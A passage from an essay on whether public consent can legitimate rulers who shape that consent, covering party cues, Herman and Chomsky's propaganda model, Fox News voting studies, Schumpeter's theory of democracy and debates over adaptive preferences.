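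(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

She now has reason to support the reform without having heard any argument for it. Someone who began 90% sure that the reform would harm her would raise her estimate of the chance that it would help her from 10% to 23%. She would still oppose it, but less firmly, much like the Danish public employees.

The account also implies that voters should ignore some endorsements. If a donor has paid for the party's support, the party might endorse the reform 80% of the time whether it helps or harms. The voter then learns nothing from the endorsement, and her estimate stays at 0.5. Robison found something close to this in the three survey experiments in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, where people followed their party significantly less when they read that lobbying or campaign donations lay behind its position.

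The complaint about tainted origin has less force against a voter who reasons like this, even if she knows little about pensions. But her conclusion is only as good as her estimates of 80% and 30%, and she needs a way to check them without relying on the party. Parties also need a reason to stay reliable. The legislators in Broockman and Butler's study faced no visible penalty for taking unwelcome positions with almost no justification, so voters may be trusting cues without doing much to keep them trustworthy.

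### What weakens a cue

If people use party cues in place of knowledge, giving them knowledge should weaken the cues' influence. Tappin and McKay tested this in two large experiments (*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, 2026). Giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not, apparently because they also needed information to think about. In a summary of the research, the NOMIS Foundation, a Swiss research funder, adds that some people may search the policy details for further hints about what their group believes, so relying less on party cues doesn't necessarily make them more independent.

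Arguments can also persuade voters to move away from their party's position. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that persuasive messages moved American partisans about as much whether or not they were told that their own party's leader took the opposite side. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* reports that people resist party cues more on issues they care about.

The effect of a single cue also fades. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt (2021) told Americans where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five issues and asked for their opinions again three days later. About half of the effect remained, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 84%. An earlier experiment by Alexander Coppock found no effect after ten days. But parties repeat their cues, so voters outside experiments may hear the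 next one before the effect of the last has faded.

Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising have an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. This is compatible with the Danish results, because most voters already know which party they prefer in a general election but may know little about a welfare reform except their party's position on it.

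Citizens are also better at learning facts than older research suggested. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2019) gave Trump's supporters corrections of his false claims. Their beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of Trump did not change. Martin Bisgaard (2019) found that Republicans and Democrats both accepted good or bad news about the economy, but Republicans were more likely to blame Obama for bad news and Democrats were more likely to credit him for good news. Correcting false beliefs may therefore make people's preferences less dependent on error without making people any quicker to withdraw their support from a leader.

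### The public as a thermostat

All this evidence concerns whether opinion moves towards leaders. It can also move the other way. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. Let *P\** be the level of policy the public prefers, *P* the actual level, and *R* the demand for more:

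R = P\* − P

Wlezien found that after US spending on defence and on a group of social programmes rose, fewer Americans wanted further increases. Voters who simply adopted whatever their government did would not react like this. Demand for more spending can fall even when nobody's preferred level has changed. If people want spending of 60, for example, and the government raises it from 50 to 65, demand falls from +10 to −5.

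The thermostat rules out less than it seems to, however. In the first section's model, the public's preferred policy is (1 − s)b + s·p, where *s* is the strength of the rulers' influence and *b* is what people would want without it. Subtracting policy, *p*, gives the demand for more:

R = (1 − s)(b − p)

Demand falls as policy rises for every value of *s* below 1. Each extra unit of policy lowers demand by a full unit when there is no influence, and by a tenth of a unit when influence is 0.9. Survey researchers usually ask people whether the government is doing too much or too little, not how much they want it to do, so the answers can show that demand falls as policy rises but not easily by how much.

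The difference is large in practice. In the bottom row of the first section's table, where *b* is 0 and policy is 0.71, demand is −0.07, so the public asks for slightly less. A government that met this demand in full would cut policy to 0.64. It would have to meet the public's demand in full 19 times to bring policy below 0.1.

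## Manufactured consent: ownership, funding and sourcing of the news

Voters learn where their party stands mostly from the news, so the people who own news organizations, fund them or supply them with stories have some influence over voters' opinions, whether or not they hold office. Critics often call the result "manufactured consent", but the phrase originally meant something different.

### From remedy to accusation

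The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that people act on pictures in their heads of a world they mostly never see, and that a crowd cannot devise a policy but can only say yes or no to one that a few organizers put to it. He therefore thought that leaders who claim to have uncovered a programme already in the public's mind are usually deceiving themselves.

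Leaders shape what the public believes partly by controlling access to facts. During the First World War, France never published its casualty lists, and Britain, America and Germany released theirs gradually so that nobody could form a single impression of the losses. "Every official is in some degree a censor," Lippmann wrote, and officials cannot decide what to withhold without some idea of what the public should believe. Leaders have the most freedom to shape opinion when a policy's burdens are remote, above all in foreign affairs. Ukraine's membership of the EU fits this description well, since most Hungarians would feel its effects only years later, if at all.

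Lippmann thought that moving people with symbols might be the only quick way to get something critical done in an emergency, but in the longer run he wanted experts to supply reliable facts to those who govern. He also saw limits to what persuasion could do. A public may come to believe that higher freight rates will rescue the railways, but that belief won't rescue them if customers refuse to pay the resulting higher prices.

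Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations industry, treated the deliberate manipulation of mass opinion as a normal and useful part of democracy in *Propaganda* (1928). He argued that it was needed because people face more choices than they can examine. In one of his examples, a piano maker gets leading architects and decorators to make music rooms fashionable instead of advertising pianos. People who now have a music room think of buying a piano and believe that the idea was their own. Bernays later called such work "the engineering of consent".

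In *Manufacturing Consent*, the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky (1988) used the phrase as an accusation. They argue that where wealth is concentrated and class interests conflict, the media can fit people into society's institutions only by "systematic propaganda". Lippmann described leaders who manufactured consent knowingly, but Herman and Chomsky had to explain how private, competing news organizations could produce propaganda without a censor and largely without intending to.

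### The five filters

Their answer, the *propaganda model*, names five "filters" through which events pass before they become news.

Owning a national newspaper or television network is very expensive, so the owners are rich people or companies that answer to investors. They appoint executives whose judgement they trust, those executives appoint editors, and reporters learn which stories the editors will accept. Stories that threaten the owners' interests therefore tend to be dropped early or, often, never proposed.

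*Advertising* can drive outlets out of business, because advertisers subsidize the papers they use and prefer affluent readers. Herman and Chomsky's example is the *Daily Herald*, a British left-wing paper that had 8.1% of national daily circulation but only 3.5% of advertising revenue. It closed in 1964, although it had almost twice as many readers as *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* combined.

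The *sourcing* filter arises because newsrooms need a steady supply of material that they can use without expensive checking, and governments and large companies provide it. A reporter can quote a general's account of a battle at once but would have to verify a villager's. Facts known only to people without a press office are left out. Reporters also have reason to soften their criticism of officials whose help they will need again. Sourcing is the most important filter for the circularity problem because it lets rulers supply much of the material the public uses to judge them.

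*Flak* means organized complaint, including lawsuits, letter campaigns and threats from legislators. Well-funded groups can produce more of it, so editors may avoid true claims that would be costly to defend. The last filter in the original model is *anticommunism*, which made it risky to sound sympathetic to an official enemy or to doubt an ally. Chomsky later argued that the "war on terror" had taken its place.

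The propaganda model is not a theory of conspiracy, and Monthly Review's *The Propaganda Model Revisited* credits it with explaining why editors and journalists are largely unaware of the compromises they make. An editor may truthfully say that no owner ever told him what to print, if the owner would not have appointed someone who needed to be told.

### One priest and a hundred other victims

Herman and Chomsky tested the model by comparing coverage of similar events that differed in their political usefulness to the United States. In October 1984, officers of communist Poland's security service murdered Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest who supported the Solidarity trade union. The book compares the *New York Times*'s coverage of his death with its coverage of the violent deaths of 100 priests, nuns and other church people in Latin America. Herman and Chomsky attribute most of these deaths to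 forces tied to governments that Washington supported.

| Victims | Articles | On the front page | Editorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerzy Popiełuszko, Poland | 78 | 10 | 3 |
| 72 church people, Latin America, 1964–78 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 church people, Guatemala, 1980–85 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Archbishop Óscar Romero, El Salvador | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Four American churchwomen, El Salvador | 26 | 3 | 0 |

The hundred victims received 57 articles, or 0.57 each, so Popiełuszko received 137 times as many as the average victim. That ratio exaggerates the bias, since no newspaper gives a hundred deaths a hundred times the coverage of one. The rows for Romero and the four women are harder to explain without bias. Romero was an archbishop shot while saying mass, yet he received about a fifth as many articles as Popiełuszko, a Polish priest. The four women were American, which normally makes a death bigger news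 in an American paper.

The difference in coverage may have other explanations. Poland put the priest's killers on trial within months, and a trial gives reporters something new to write about every day, whereas El Salvador convicted nobody of Romero's murder. Herman and Chomsky could reply that editors can also choose to cover a government's failure to prosecute. But they chose the pairs themselves, so a stronger test would draw cases at random from a full list of killings and predict the coverage in advance. Even that would not show which filter was responsible, because reliance on American officials as sources could produce the same figures under any owner.

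### Objections to the model

Critics point out that elites often disagree and that the press reports their disagreements, as it did over Vietnam and Watergate. Defenders reply that the model predicts such coverage, because the filters remove only views that fall outside the elite debate. Herman and Chomsky argue that mainstream critics of the Vietnam War asked whether it was worth the lives and money spent on it, but rarely whether the United States had a right to fight it.

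This reply preserves the model but narrows it, since a public that hears both sides whenever powerful people disagree has a real, if limited, choice. The reply also requires a definition of elite agreement that is independent of the coverage. Otherwise, any published criticism can count as within the permitted range.

The model is hard to test for another reason. Chomsky has argued that it predicts its own neglect by mainstream commentators, which lets its supporters treat rejection as confirmation. Its defenders can fairly answer that the paired comparisons could have contradicted it.

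A further objection is that audiences argue with the news, as the better-informed viewers did in the New Haven agenda-setting experiments. Defenders say the model is meant to describe only what the media produce, not its effects. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of news, but "manufacturing consent" is a claim about the public, and supporting it requires evidence that slanted coverage changes what people think or how they vote.

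### Fox News and its viewers

Some of the best evidence comes from Fox News, a conservative American channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies in about 20% of towns carried it, and neighbouring towns often got it in different years for reasons such as the timing of contracts. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) uses these accidental differences to compare voting in 9,256 towns.

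Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it. These towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before Fox arrived. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel gained the party about 200,000 votes nationwide, probably enough to change the outcome in 2000, since 537 votes in Florida decided the election. The effect was smaller where viewers had more cable channels to choose from.

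The effect on people who actually watched was larger, since most people in a town with Fox did not watch it. In one estimate, having the channel raised the Republican share by 0.42 points and the share of people watching by 12.7 points. The proportion of viewers it won over, among those not already voting Republican, was therefore

1.024 × 0.42 / 12.7 = 3.4%

where 1.024 adjusts for turnout and for how many people were open to persuasion. A comparison of towns within the same county gives 8.3%. If only people who watched for at least a full half-hour in a week count as viewers, the range becomes 12 to 28%.

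Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later found in *Bias in Cable News* that nearly 40% of the towns in the comparison group actually had Fox in 2000. Random errors of that kind would normally make an effect look smaller, but with better data the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu used a different source of chance variation, Fox News's channel number on the local cable system. People watch channels with low numbers more, and Fox's number depended largely on when it joined each system. The number did not predict how an area had voted before Fox existed, or how much Fox was watched by local satellite subscribers, who had a different line-up. Among people who watched more Fox because of a lower number, an extra 2.5 minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points.

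They then built a model in which viewers choose channels close to their own views and gradually move towards what they watch. In the model, removing Fox from cable lowers the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the channel's audience grew and its slant became more conservative. A single owner of Fox, CNN and MSNBC in 2008 who cared only about votes could have produced results up to 29 points apart, depending on which party the owner favoured. These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, and the 29 points is a worst case, but it suggests that having several owners provides much of the protection against *control by an interested agent*.

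Neither study could observe individual viewers changing their minds. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, recruited 763 people who watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, according to Fortune (2022). During September 2020 they paid more than 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week, and quizzed them on what they saw.

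Afterwards, the CNN group were 11 points less likely than the others to say that the president should prioritize violent protests over the coronavirus, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also rated Donald Trump somewhat lower. But they did not change their party or their views on race and climate (*On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2022).

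Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes to *partisan coverage filtering*, which Picot describes in *Priority Theme Spotlight* as reporting information selectively, depending on whether it helps the network's side. The researchers told the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction that they had not asked the CNN group to give up Fox, so the study may understate the effects. Few viewers would try the experiment unpaid. Broockman told Poynter (2022), a journalism institute, that partisan media has power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

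All this evidence concerns the effects of slant, and owners may not be its main cause. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's study of American newspapers (2010) found that a paper's slant followed its readers' politics much more than its owner's. Television may differ, since Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain (2019) found that local stations moved to the right and covered more national politics after the conservative Sinclair group bought them. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that in 2008 a more centrist Fox would have added about 35 minutes to the roughly 60 that the average person watched each week. But they do not conclude that its owners gave up profit to influence votes, since cable companies may pay more for a distinctive channel.

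### Grievances that never arise

The Fox studies compare one existing channel with others, so they cannot detect the effect of an omission that all channels share. Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) includes this kind of influence in a theory of power with three dimensions. In the first, one side wins an open dispute. In the second, it keeps an issue off the agenda, so that people with a complaint get no hearing. In the third, it shapes what people want, so that they have no complaint to make.

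Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson thought that U.S. Steel's reputation for power had kept people from raising the issue, even though the company had done little openly to stop them, and Lukes added that people would presumably prefer not to be poisoned.

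It is hard to know what people would want if nobody had shaped their wants. Gary's residents may have wanted cleaner air but feared for their jobs. If so, their silence reflected a hard choice, and their preferences were their own. The political scientist James Scott argued in 1990 that subordinate people often see their situation clearly and keep quiet because speaking is dangerous. An observer who insists that they would "really" want something else may only be substituting his own values for theirs.

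Lukes proposed looking for indirect evidence, such as what people do when the power over them weakens, or what similar people want in places where it is absent. This amounts to estimating *b* in the first section's model, the opinion people would hold without their rulers' influence. The approach worked fairly well for Gary because neighboring East Chicago had similar industry and smoke. When the same few news organizations serve a whole country, there may be no similar place outside their influence to compare it with.

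## Schumpeter's answer: competition between leaders

It is very hard to work out what people would want if nobody in power had influenced them. Joseph Schumpeter's theory of democracy, which he set out in two chapters of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), has the large advantage of not requiring an answer. He accepted that leaders create much of public opinion, and concluded that democracy is a way of choosing rulers by making them compete for votes, rather than a way of carrying out the people's will.

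### Citizens without a definite will

In the earlier of the two chapters, *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, Schumpeter attacks the view that the people decide public questions by electing representatives to carry out their will. He argues that citizens would first need a will more definite than vague impulses and slogans, and would also need to judge the facts independently of pressure groups and propaganda.

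Schumpeter thinks people form fairly definite and rational views on matters they can see and influence, such as their family, job, town or trade union. They can also have definite views on national policies that directly affect their income, though he expects them to think mainly of the short run. On most other national and international questions, he thinks the typical citizen makes less effort than in a game of bridge, where mistakes soon hurt the player. A voter who misjudges a treaty usually faces no such consequence. More information makes little difference, because people have no strong reason to use it. Even a lawyer who studies a brief critically will not read the political news with the same care.

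Politicians, business interests and idealists can therefore create the popular will "within very wide limits", which makes it "the product and not the motive power of the political process". They use advertisers' methods, such as repetition and pleasant associations, but are less likely to be found out. A picture of a pretty girl cannot sell a bad cigarette for ever, because smokers try the cigarette and learn that it is bad. Voters can seldom try out a policy with little expense or harm, and when they do try one, the results are hard to interpret.

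For Schumpeter, a want can be genuine even if others influenced it. Manufacturers may have helped to create the desire for shoes, he says, but it is a genuine want now because long experience has taught buyers what they like. He admits in a footnote that genuine wants are partly the result of past propaganda and are difficult to distinguish from manufactured ones. His appeal to experience is a sensible reply to the objection from tainted origin, because where an opinion came from matters less once experience has tested it. But it does not help much with foreign policy, where people rarely get that experience.

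Schumpeter also argues that a dictator can sometimes satisfy the public better than an elected assembly could. In 1801 Napoleon reached an agreement with the pope that restored Catholic worship in France while keeping the church under the state's authority. The agreement was very popular, but Schumpeter thinks that neither the Catholics nor their opponents could have voted for it, since each side would have held out for more. If he is right, policy can closely match what people want without democracy, so this match cannot be what makes a government democratic.

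### Choosing the people who decide

Schumpeter argues that a country is democratic if its leaders gain the power to decide issues by competing for votes. He rejects the view that voters decide the issues themselves and elect representatives to carry out their decisions. In his account, leaders pass laws in the course of competing for votes, much as firms produce goods in the course of seeking profits.

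Schumpeter's main example is William Gladstone, who had given up the leadership of Britain's Liberal Party some years before 1879. The Conservative government seemed likely to win the next election. Gladstone then made a series of speeches about Turkish atrocities, which roused so much enthusiasm that the Liberals won and had to take him back as leader. Gladstone had created the opinion that put him in office, and Schumpeter regards this as a dramatic case of what happens in every democracy.

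Under this theory, a leader does not have the people's authority for particular policies. Orbán could not have claimed a mandate from the vote he held on Ukraine, however many people took part. His right to decide would have come from winning the previous election, and would have ended when he lost the next. Schumpeter believes that voters normally control their leaders only by refusing to re-elect them. He even disapproves of voters writing to members of parliament to influence what they do.

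Voters can still remove a government. Where anyone may compete for office, there is also usually a good deal of free discussion and a fairly free press. Some popular wishes still have an effect. Unemployed people, for example, may want benefits for decades without result, until a leader sees that the idea could win votes and takes it up.

Schumpeter's theory escapes the circularity problem only in part. It no longer says that consent authorizes policies, but leaders also influence voters' choice of leader, and Schumpeter calls this influence an essential part of democracy. If a ruler can create support for himself, his claim to office is circular in the way that the claim for his policies was. Schumpeter could reply that he was describing democracy, not justifying it. Someone who wants a justification has to argue that rivals counteract each other's influence, so that none of them creates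 his own support. That justification would depend on the quality of the competition, but Schumpeter's definition admits unfair and even fraudulent contests, as long as nobody prevents competition by force.

Even as a description, the theory may leave out a kind of democratic change that Schumpeter himself recognised. Medearis (1997), in *Schumpeter, the New Deal, and Democracy*, points out that Schumpeter elsewhere treated democracy as a force that was transforming society. He saw labour politics and the New Deal as signs that workers were breaking down workplace hierarchy, a change he deplored. It is hard to see how workers could have done this if ordinary people only accept or refuse leaders.

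### Control without a formed will

Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, argues that Schumpeter gave up more than he needed to. He grants, for the sake of argument, that voters are often ignorant, indifferent and easily led, but denies that this shows they do not rule.

Schumpeter never sets out the reasoning in full, so Ingham reconstructs it as follows. The people control an issue only if they have a collective will about it, and they have a collective will only if each citizen has a will of their own about it. On most issues the typical citizen has none, so the people control very little. Ingham is willing to accept all of this except the claim that control requires a collective will.

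Suppose an autocrat can dismiss the head of the central bank whenever he likes, but knows nothing about monetary policy and has no opinion on interest rates. The banker sets rates as he thinks best, but would change them at once if the autocrat asked, to keep his job. The autocrat seems to control rates even before he starts to care about them. Similarly, a billionaire who buys a newspaper and leaves its editors alone still controls its coverage, which is why people worry about the purchase.

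Similarly, a people has *popular control* over a policy area if the government would adopt any policy in that area that the people collectively wanted. They need not want any policy at present, but they must be capable of wanting one. Otherwise, a man in a coma could count as controlling a country. Elections may give the people this control, as the autocrat's threat of dismissal gives it to him.

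Moving from one autocrat to a people raises two difficulties. The first is that one majority may prefer policy x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x, so that no policy is clearly the majority's choice. Ingham sets this aside because he thinks any workable definition of a collective will would serve his argument just as well. The second is practical, since the autocrat needs only to pick up the telephone, but millions of voters have to hear of a decision, form a view and convince politicians that votes depend on it. They can probably do this for pensions, but it is much less clear that they can do it for a decision that a government takes overnight.

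### Control despite manipulation

Schumpeter also thought that the people could not be in control if leaders could manipulate what the people want. Ingham replies with an example of a different autocrat, who asks an adviser how a policy would affect unemployment. The adviser can convince him of any answer, true or false. Even so, the policy will go ahead only if the autocrat wants it, which is why the adviser misleads him and not somebody else.

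This seems right about the word "control", but the first section's model shows that such control may be worth little. Popular control corresponds to full responsiveness (r = 1), and even then, rulers who had influence of 0.9 and argued directly for their aim got nine-tenths of what they wanted.

Ingham thinks the manipulation is harmful because it can leave people in control of policy but not of the outcomes that made them care about policy. He compares them to an investor who knows nothing about finance and has a self-serving adviser. The investor controls his portfolio, since nobody can buy or sell without his agreement, but he does not control when he will be able to retire. Similarly, voters who believe a false account of what causes unemployment might get every economic policy they ask for and still lose their jobs.

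### When the adviser becomes the ruler

Suppose now the adviser can make the autocrat want any policy. The autocrat still controls policy, but the adviser controls it through him. Most people would say the adviser is the real ruler. Aristotle made the same complaint about demagogues, who are powerful because the people have power over everything and the demagogues have power over the people's opinion.

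For Ingham, *popular rule* therefore requires both popular control over policy and that no agent or group have *dominating control* over opinion, the power to give the popular will any content they choose. Influence over opinion is compatible with popular rule, just as an autocrat who consults economists is still an autocrat even if they may sometimes mislead him.

The evidence that voters take positions from their parties shows that parties influence them. Ingham doubts that it shows dominating control, because voters may be treating a party's position as a sign of what a policy is like. If a conservative party suddenly proposed a massive expansion of welfare, many of its supporters would conclude that its positions were no longer a reliable sign. He accepts that parties can make smaller departures from their usual positions without this reaction. They may be able to depart further than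 he suggests, since many supporters of Danish parties went from opposing welfare cuts to backing them when their party did.

In the model, dominating control means s = 1, where rulers can move opinion wherever they want. Rulers with influence of 0.9 do not have it, so on a strict reading of Ingham's distinction the people rule, even though they get very little of what they would otherwise have wanted. Ingham allows that manipulation can weaken popular rule without ending it. But then we need to know how close the most powerful group comes to dominating control, not just that no group has it.

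### Whether rivals will object

Parties usually disagree, which makes it difficult for any one of them to dominate opinion. Suppose that 40% of voters adopt whatever position one party takes, another 40% follow its rival, and 20% judge for themselves. When the parties disagree, the 20% decide which side has a majority. When the parties agree, at least 80% of voters support the policy, whatever the other 20% conclude.

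Ingham expects such a consensus to break down. If a policy lacks independent popular support, some party could win votes by opposing it, and if the established parties all refuse, a new one can do so. He compares politicians with producers in a competitive market, who cannot control the price of their product even as a group. His argument depends on this claim, which he presents as a plausible conjecture without offering evidence for it.

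Producers can control the price if they form a cartel. Schumpeter compared parties to a trade association, which regulates competition among its members. He noted that a government and its opposition may tacitly leave an issue alone because it is technically difficult or they fear it would set one section of the country against another. Ingham would say that a system in which this happens regularly is not genuinely competitive. That reply is fair, but it leaves open how many existing democracies are genuinely competitive. It would also make the claim true by definition unless competition can be measured separately, such as by how often new parties win seats.

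New parties face high barriers in some countries. Where each district elects one member, a party with 15% of the vote everywhere may win no seats. Proportional representation would lower that barrier, but Schumpeter did not think that democracy required it, and warned that it could prevent efficient government. This is consistent with his view that elections only need to produce a government. Anyone who relies on new parties to break up a consensus has to require more of an electoral system than he did.

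A more basic problem is that the consensus may have made the policy popular. A politician who looks at the polls will then see no discontent to exploit. He would have to bet that he could create some, and risk looking foolish or disloyal in the meantime. Hungary's new government may have made this calculation when it delayed lifting Orbán's block on Ukraine, and decided that accepting the public opinion it inherited was safer than arguing against it.

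Rivals may also object too late. Schumpeter accepted that nobody can fool all the people all the time, but replied that history is made up of short-run situations. If all parties support a war and the public turns against it three years later, a new party may gain support as a result, but it can't undo the war.

### Elections that turn on luck

Competition protects voters only if politicians expect to lose votes for doing what voters oppose. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Achen and Bartels argue that politicians mostly do not lose votes this way. In their account, people vote mainly out of party loyalty and adjust their policy views, and even their beliefs about basic facts, to fit it. When the parties are evenly matched, the result often depends on things like an economic upturn the government did not cause. Achen and Bartels call the outcomes essentially random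 and conclude that voters do not control policy even indirectly.

This objection is more damaging than Schumpeter's. Ingham can accept that voters have no opinions, or that their opinions are manipulated, as long as politicians would respond if voters wanted something. But if votes barely depend on policy, politicians have little reason to respond.

But luck alone does not remove the incentive. In an invented example, a government expects half the vote, and unpredictable events move the result with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a policy loses it one point, the government's chance of winning falls from 50% to 37%, which most politicians would take seriously, but if the policy loses only a tenth of a point, the chance falls to about 49%. Popular control could therefore be fairly strong on the few issues that move many votes and almost absent on the rest, even if luck decides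 most close elections.

Law & Liberty's *What Democracy Is, and Isn't* finds Achen and Bartels's attack on the usual picture of elections persuasive, but finds their alternative, which starts from group identities and parties, confused. Pomona College class notes on their book object that it concentrates on the United States, where two parties split the vote and uninformed voters drift between them. Countries with many parties may differ. The notes also say the book needs more comparison between democracy and other systems. That comparison matters because even an election with a random result removes rulers who would prefer to stay.

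### A defence that needs no popular will

The political theorist Samuel Bagg bases his defence of democracy on such a comparison in *The Dispersion of Power* (2024). He agrees that elections cannot achieve popular rule, but values them because they help protect public power from *capture*, which happens when a class, group or individual gets hold of the state and uses it for private ends.

Bagg made a similar argument in an earlier paper, *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, which considers a state run by able officials who choose their own successors, as some admirers of China's system recommend. Scientists also choose their successors and pass on their biases, but no single body controls science, so dissenters can find a place elsewhere. Civil servants in a democracy work in a centralized organization, but they answer to elected politicians. The state run by officials has neither safeguard,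 so once a faction takes it over, nobody outside has a regular way to remove the faction.

Bagg accepts that voters are ignorant and biased and that elections are a crude instrument. But votes give poor and badly connected people a way, in principle, to use the state to take power back, and he thinks the threat of this often matters more than its use. We can see politicians lose office over a scandal, but not what they refrained from doing for fear of losing it. Elections also give their rivals a constant reason to watch them and damage their reputation.

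Bagg shares Schumpeter's doubts about the popular will but wants much more than competitive elections. He thinks that unequal wealth and social influence weaken the votes of people who have little of either. In a passage from the book quoted by the University of Münster, he calls for reforms that let citizens punish misconduct by elites, policies that redistribute power, and above all organization among groups that lack power. He sees strikes and protests as a permanent part of democracy, not a sign that it has failed.

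Because Schumpeter does not claim that opinion authorizes the government, the objection from tainted origin has little force against his theory. The other two objections still matter, but as serious practical dangers. An agent who controlled opinion could capture the state by winning elections, and rulers would have no fear of being voted out by people who approved of whatever they did. Schumpeter also needs a way to recognize capture. If a policy that benefits a few people is popular, an observer has to decide whether it serves the public or whether those few have persuaded the public that it does. This brings back much of the difficulty of knowing what people would want without that persuasion.

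*Avoiding capture*, a review of Bagg's book, praises it but objects that it deals almost exclusively with domination by the very rich. The book may therefore overlook other sources of capture. For example, Orbán's main advantages in the campaign on Ukraine were public television and the state's mailing lists, which came with his office.

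## Counting preferences as they are or changing them by discussion

Schumpeter avoided part of the circularity problem by giving up the claim that governments carry out the people's will. Theorists who want to keep that claim must decide how to treat preferences that rulers or circumstances helped form. On the *aggregative* view, preferences are taken as given, and politics should combine them fairly. On the *transformative* view, politics should also improve them, mainly through public discussion. The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Nino, in *The constitution of deliberative democracy*, asks whether democracy is valuable because it can transform preferences or because it leaves them unchanged.

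If we count preferences as they are, we also count any that rulers have shaped, but trying to improve people's preferences may give rulers an excuse to shape them further.

### The market and the forum

In *The Market and the Forum*, Jon Elster (1986) takes social choice theory as the clearest form of the aggregative view. This theory studies methods for combining individuals' rankings of options into one collective ranking. A good method should, for example, count everyone equally and never rank an option above one that everybody prefers to it. The theory takes people's rankings as given, so a preference that a campaign produced last week counts as much as one held for a lifetime.

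A good reason for this indifference is that officials who could discount badly formed preferences would be tempted to discount their opponents' preferences. Elster imagines a social choice theorist objecting that power-seekers would misuse any institution for weeding out bad preferences, and that the result would be worse than the bad preferences.

He himself objects that the theory treats voting like shopping. Someone who buys uncomfortable shoes mostly hurts himself, so nobody else needs to approve of his reasons, but a voter also chooses for other people, who can fairly object if he votes out of spite. Counting votes might stop people from dumping rubbish in each other's backyards, but not from leaving it to future generations, who have no vote.

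Voters may also misreport what they want. According to results Elster cites, only two methods always reward honesty when voters may rank the options in any order. One lets a single person decide, and the other is a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of first choices.

### Wants that fit what is available

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we count his preferences as they are, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. His dislike of the grapes is an *adaptive preference*, one that a person has adjusted to fit the available options.

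Adaptive preferences can create circularity without any propaganda. If people in Gary had stopped wanting clean air because they never expected to get it, U.S. Steel could have cited their contentment without having tried to persuade them. We cannot correct for this by assuming people really want whatever they lack, since some people want things because they cannot have them.

Elster would like to count only autonomous preferences, but admits that he cannot define them. He describes them as preferences not shaped by "irrelevant causal processes", a description he calls unhelpful, and lists some of these processes, including conformity and resistance to anything new. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he suggests making the missing option available as a partial test. A preference that people adapted to their situation will tend to reverse, whereas one they learned from experience will tend to last.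 The fox in the fable would probably eat the grapes if he could reach them, but patients who still prefer public hospitals after trying both public and private ones have probably learned something. But the government whose policy is in question may also decide whether to offer the alternative.

Another proposal is to filter preferences before counting them. The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), argued that people can do this for themselves. A voter who would enjoy seeing a rival town lose its hospital could set that wish aside when she votes. No official has to judge her motives, which answers much of the worry about censorship. But she can filter out only the wishes she recognizes as bad. If a campaign has misled her about hospitals, she has no reason to suspect the resulting preference.

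### Preferences that follow the law

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Preferences and Politics* (1991) that a government cannot be neutral just by respecting existing preferences, because its own laws helped to produce them. Laws decide who owns what, and people often value a thing more once they own it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990), students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could end up with either a mug or cash, and differed only in whether they already owned the mug.

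Suppose that clean air works the same way, and that a factory gains £200 a year per resident by polluting (the numbers are invented). If the law allows pollution, residents would pay at most £100 each to stop it. That is less than the factory gains, so a government that respects preferences lets the pollution continue. If the law instead gives residents a right to clean air, they would want £300 each to give it up. That is more than the factory could offer, so the same government keeps the air clean.

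People's preferences therefore support whichever law is already in force, so they cannot show which law is better. This is much like the case where s = r = 1 in the first section's model, when any policy could count as what the public wanted. But the problem arises only when the factory's gain lies between the two valuations. If the factory gained £50 per resident, both calculations would favour clean air, and if it gained £400, both would favour pollution, so preferences shaped by law can still settle many questions.

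Sunstein concluded that democracies may sometimes act against the preferences people show as consumers. People who mostly watch comedies may still vote for serious public broadcasting, because as citizens they think their country should have it. Acting against their viewing habits seems right when they have voted for it, but is harder to defend when a government merely assumes they would.

### Why discussion might help

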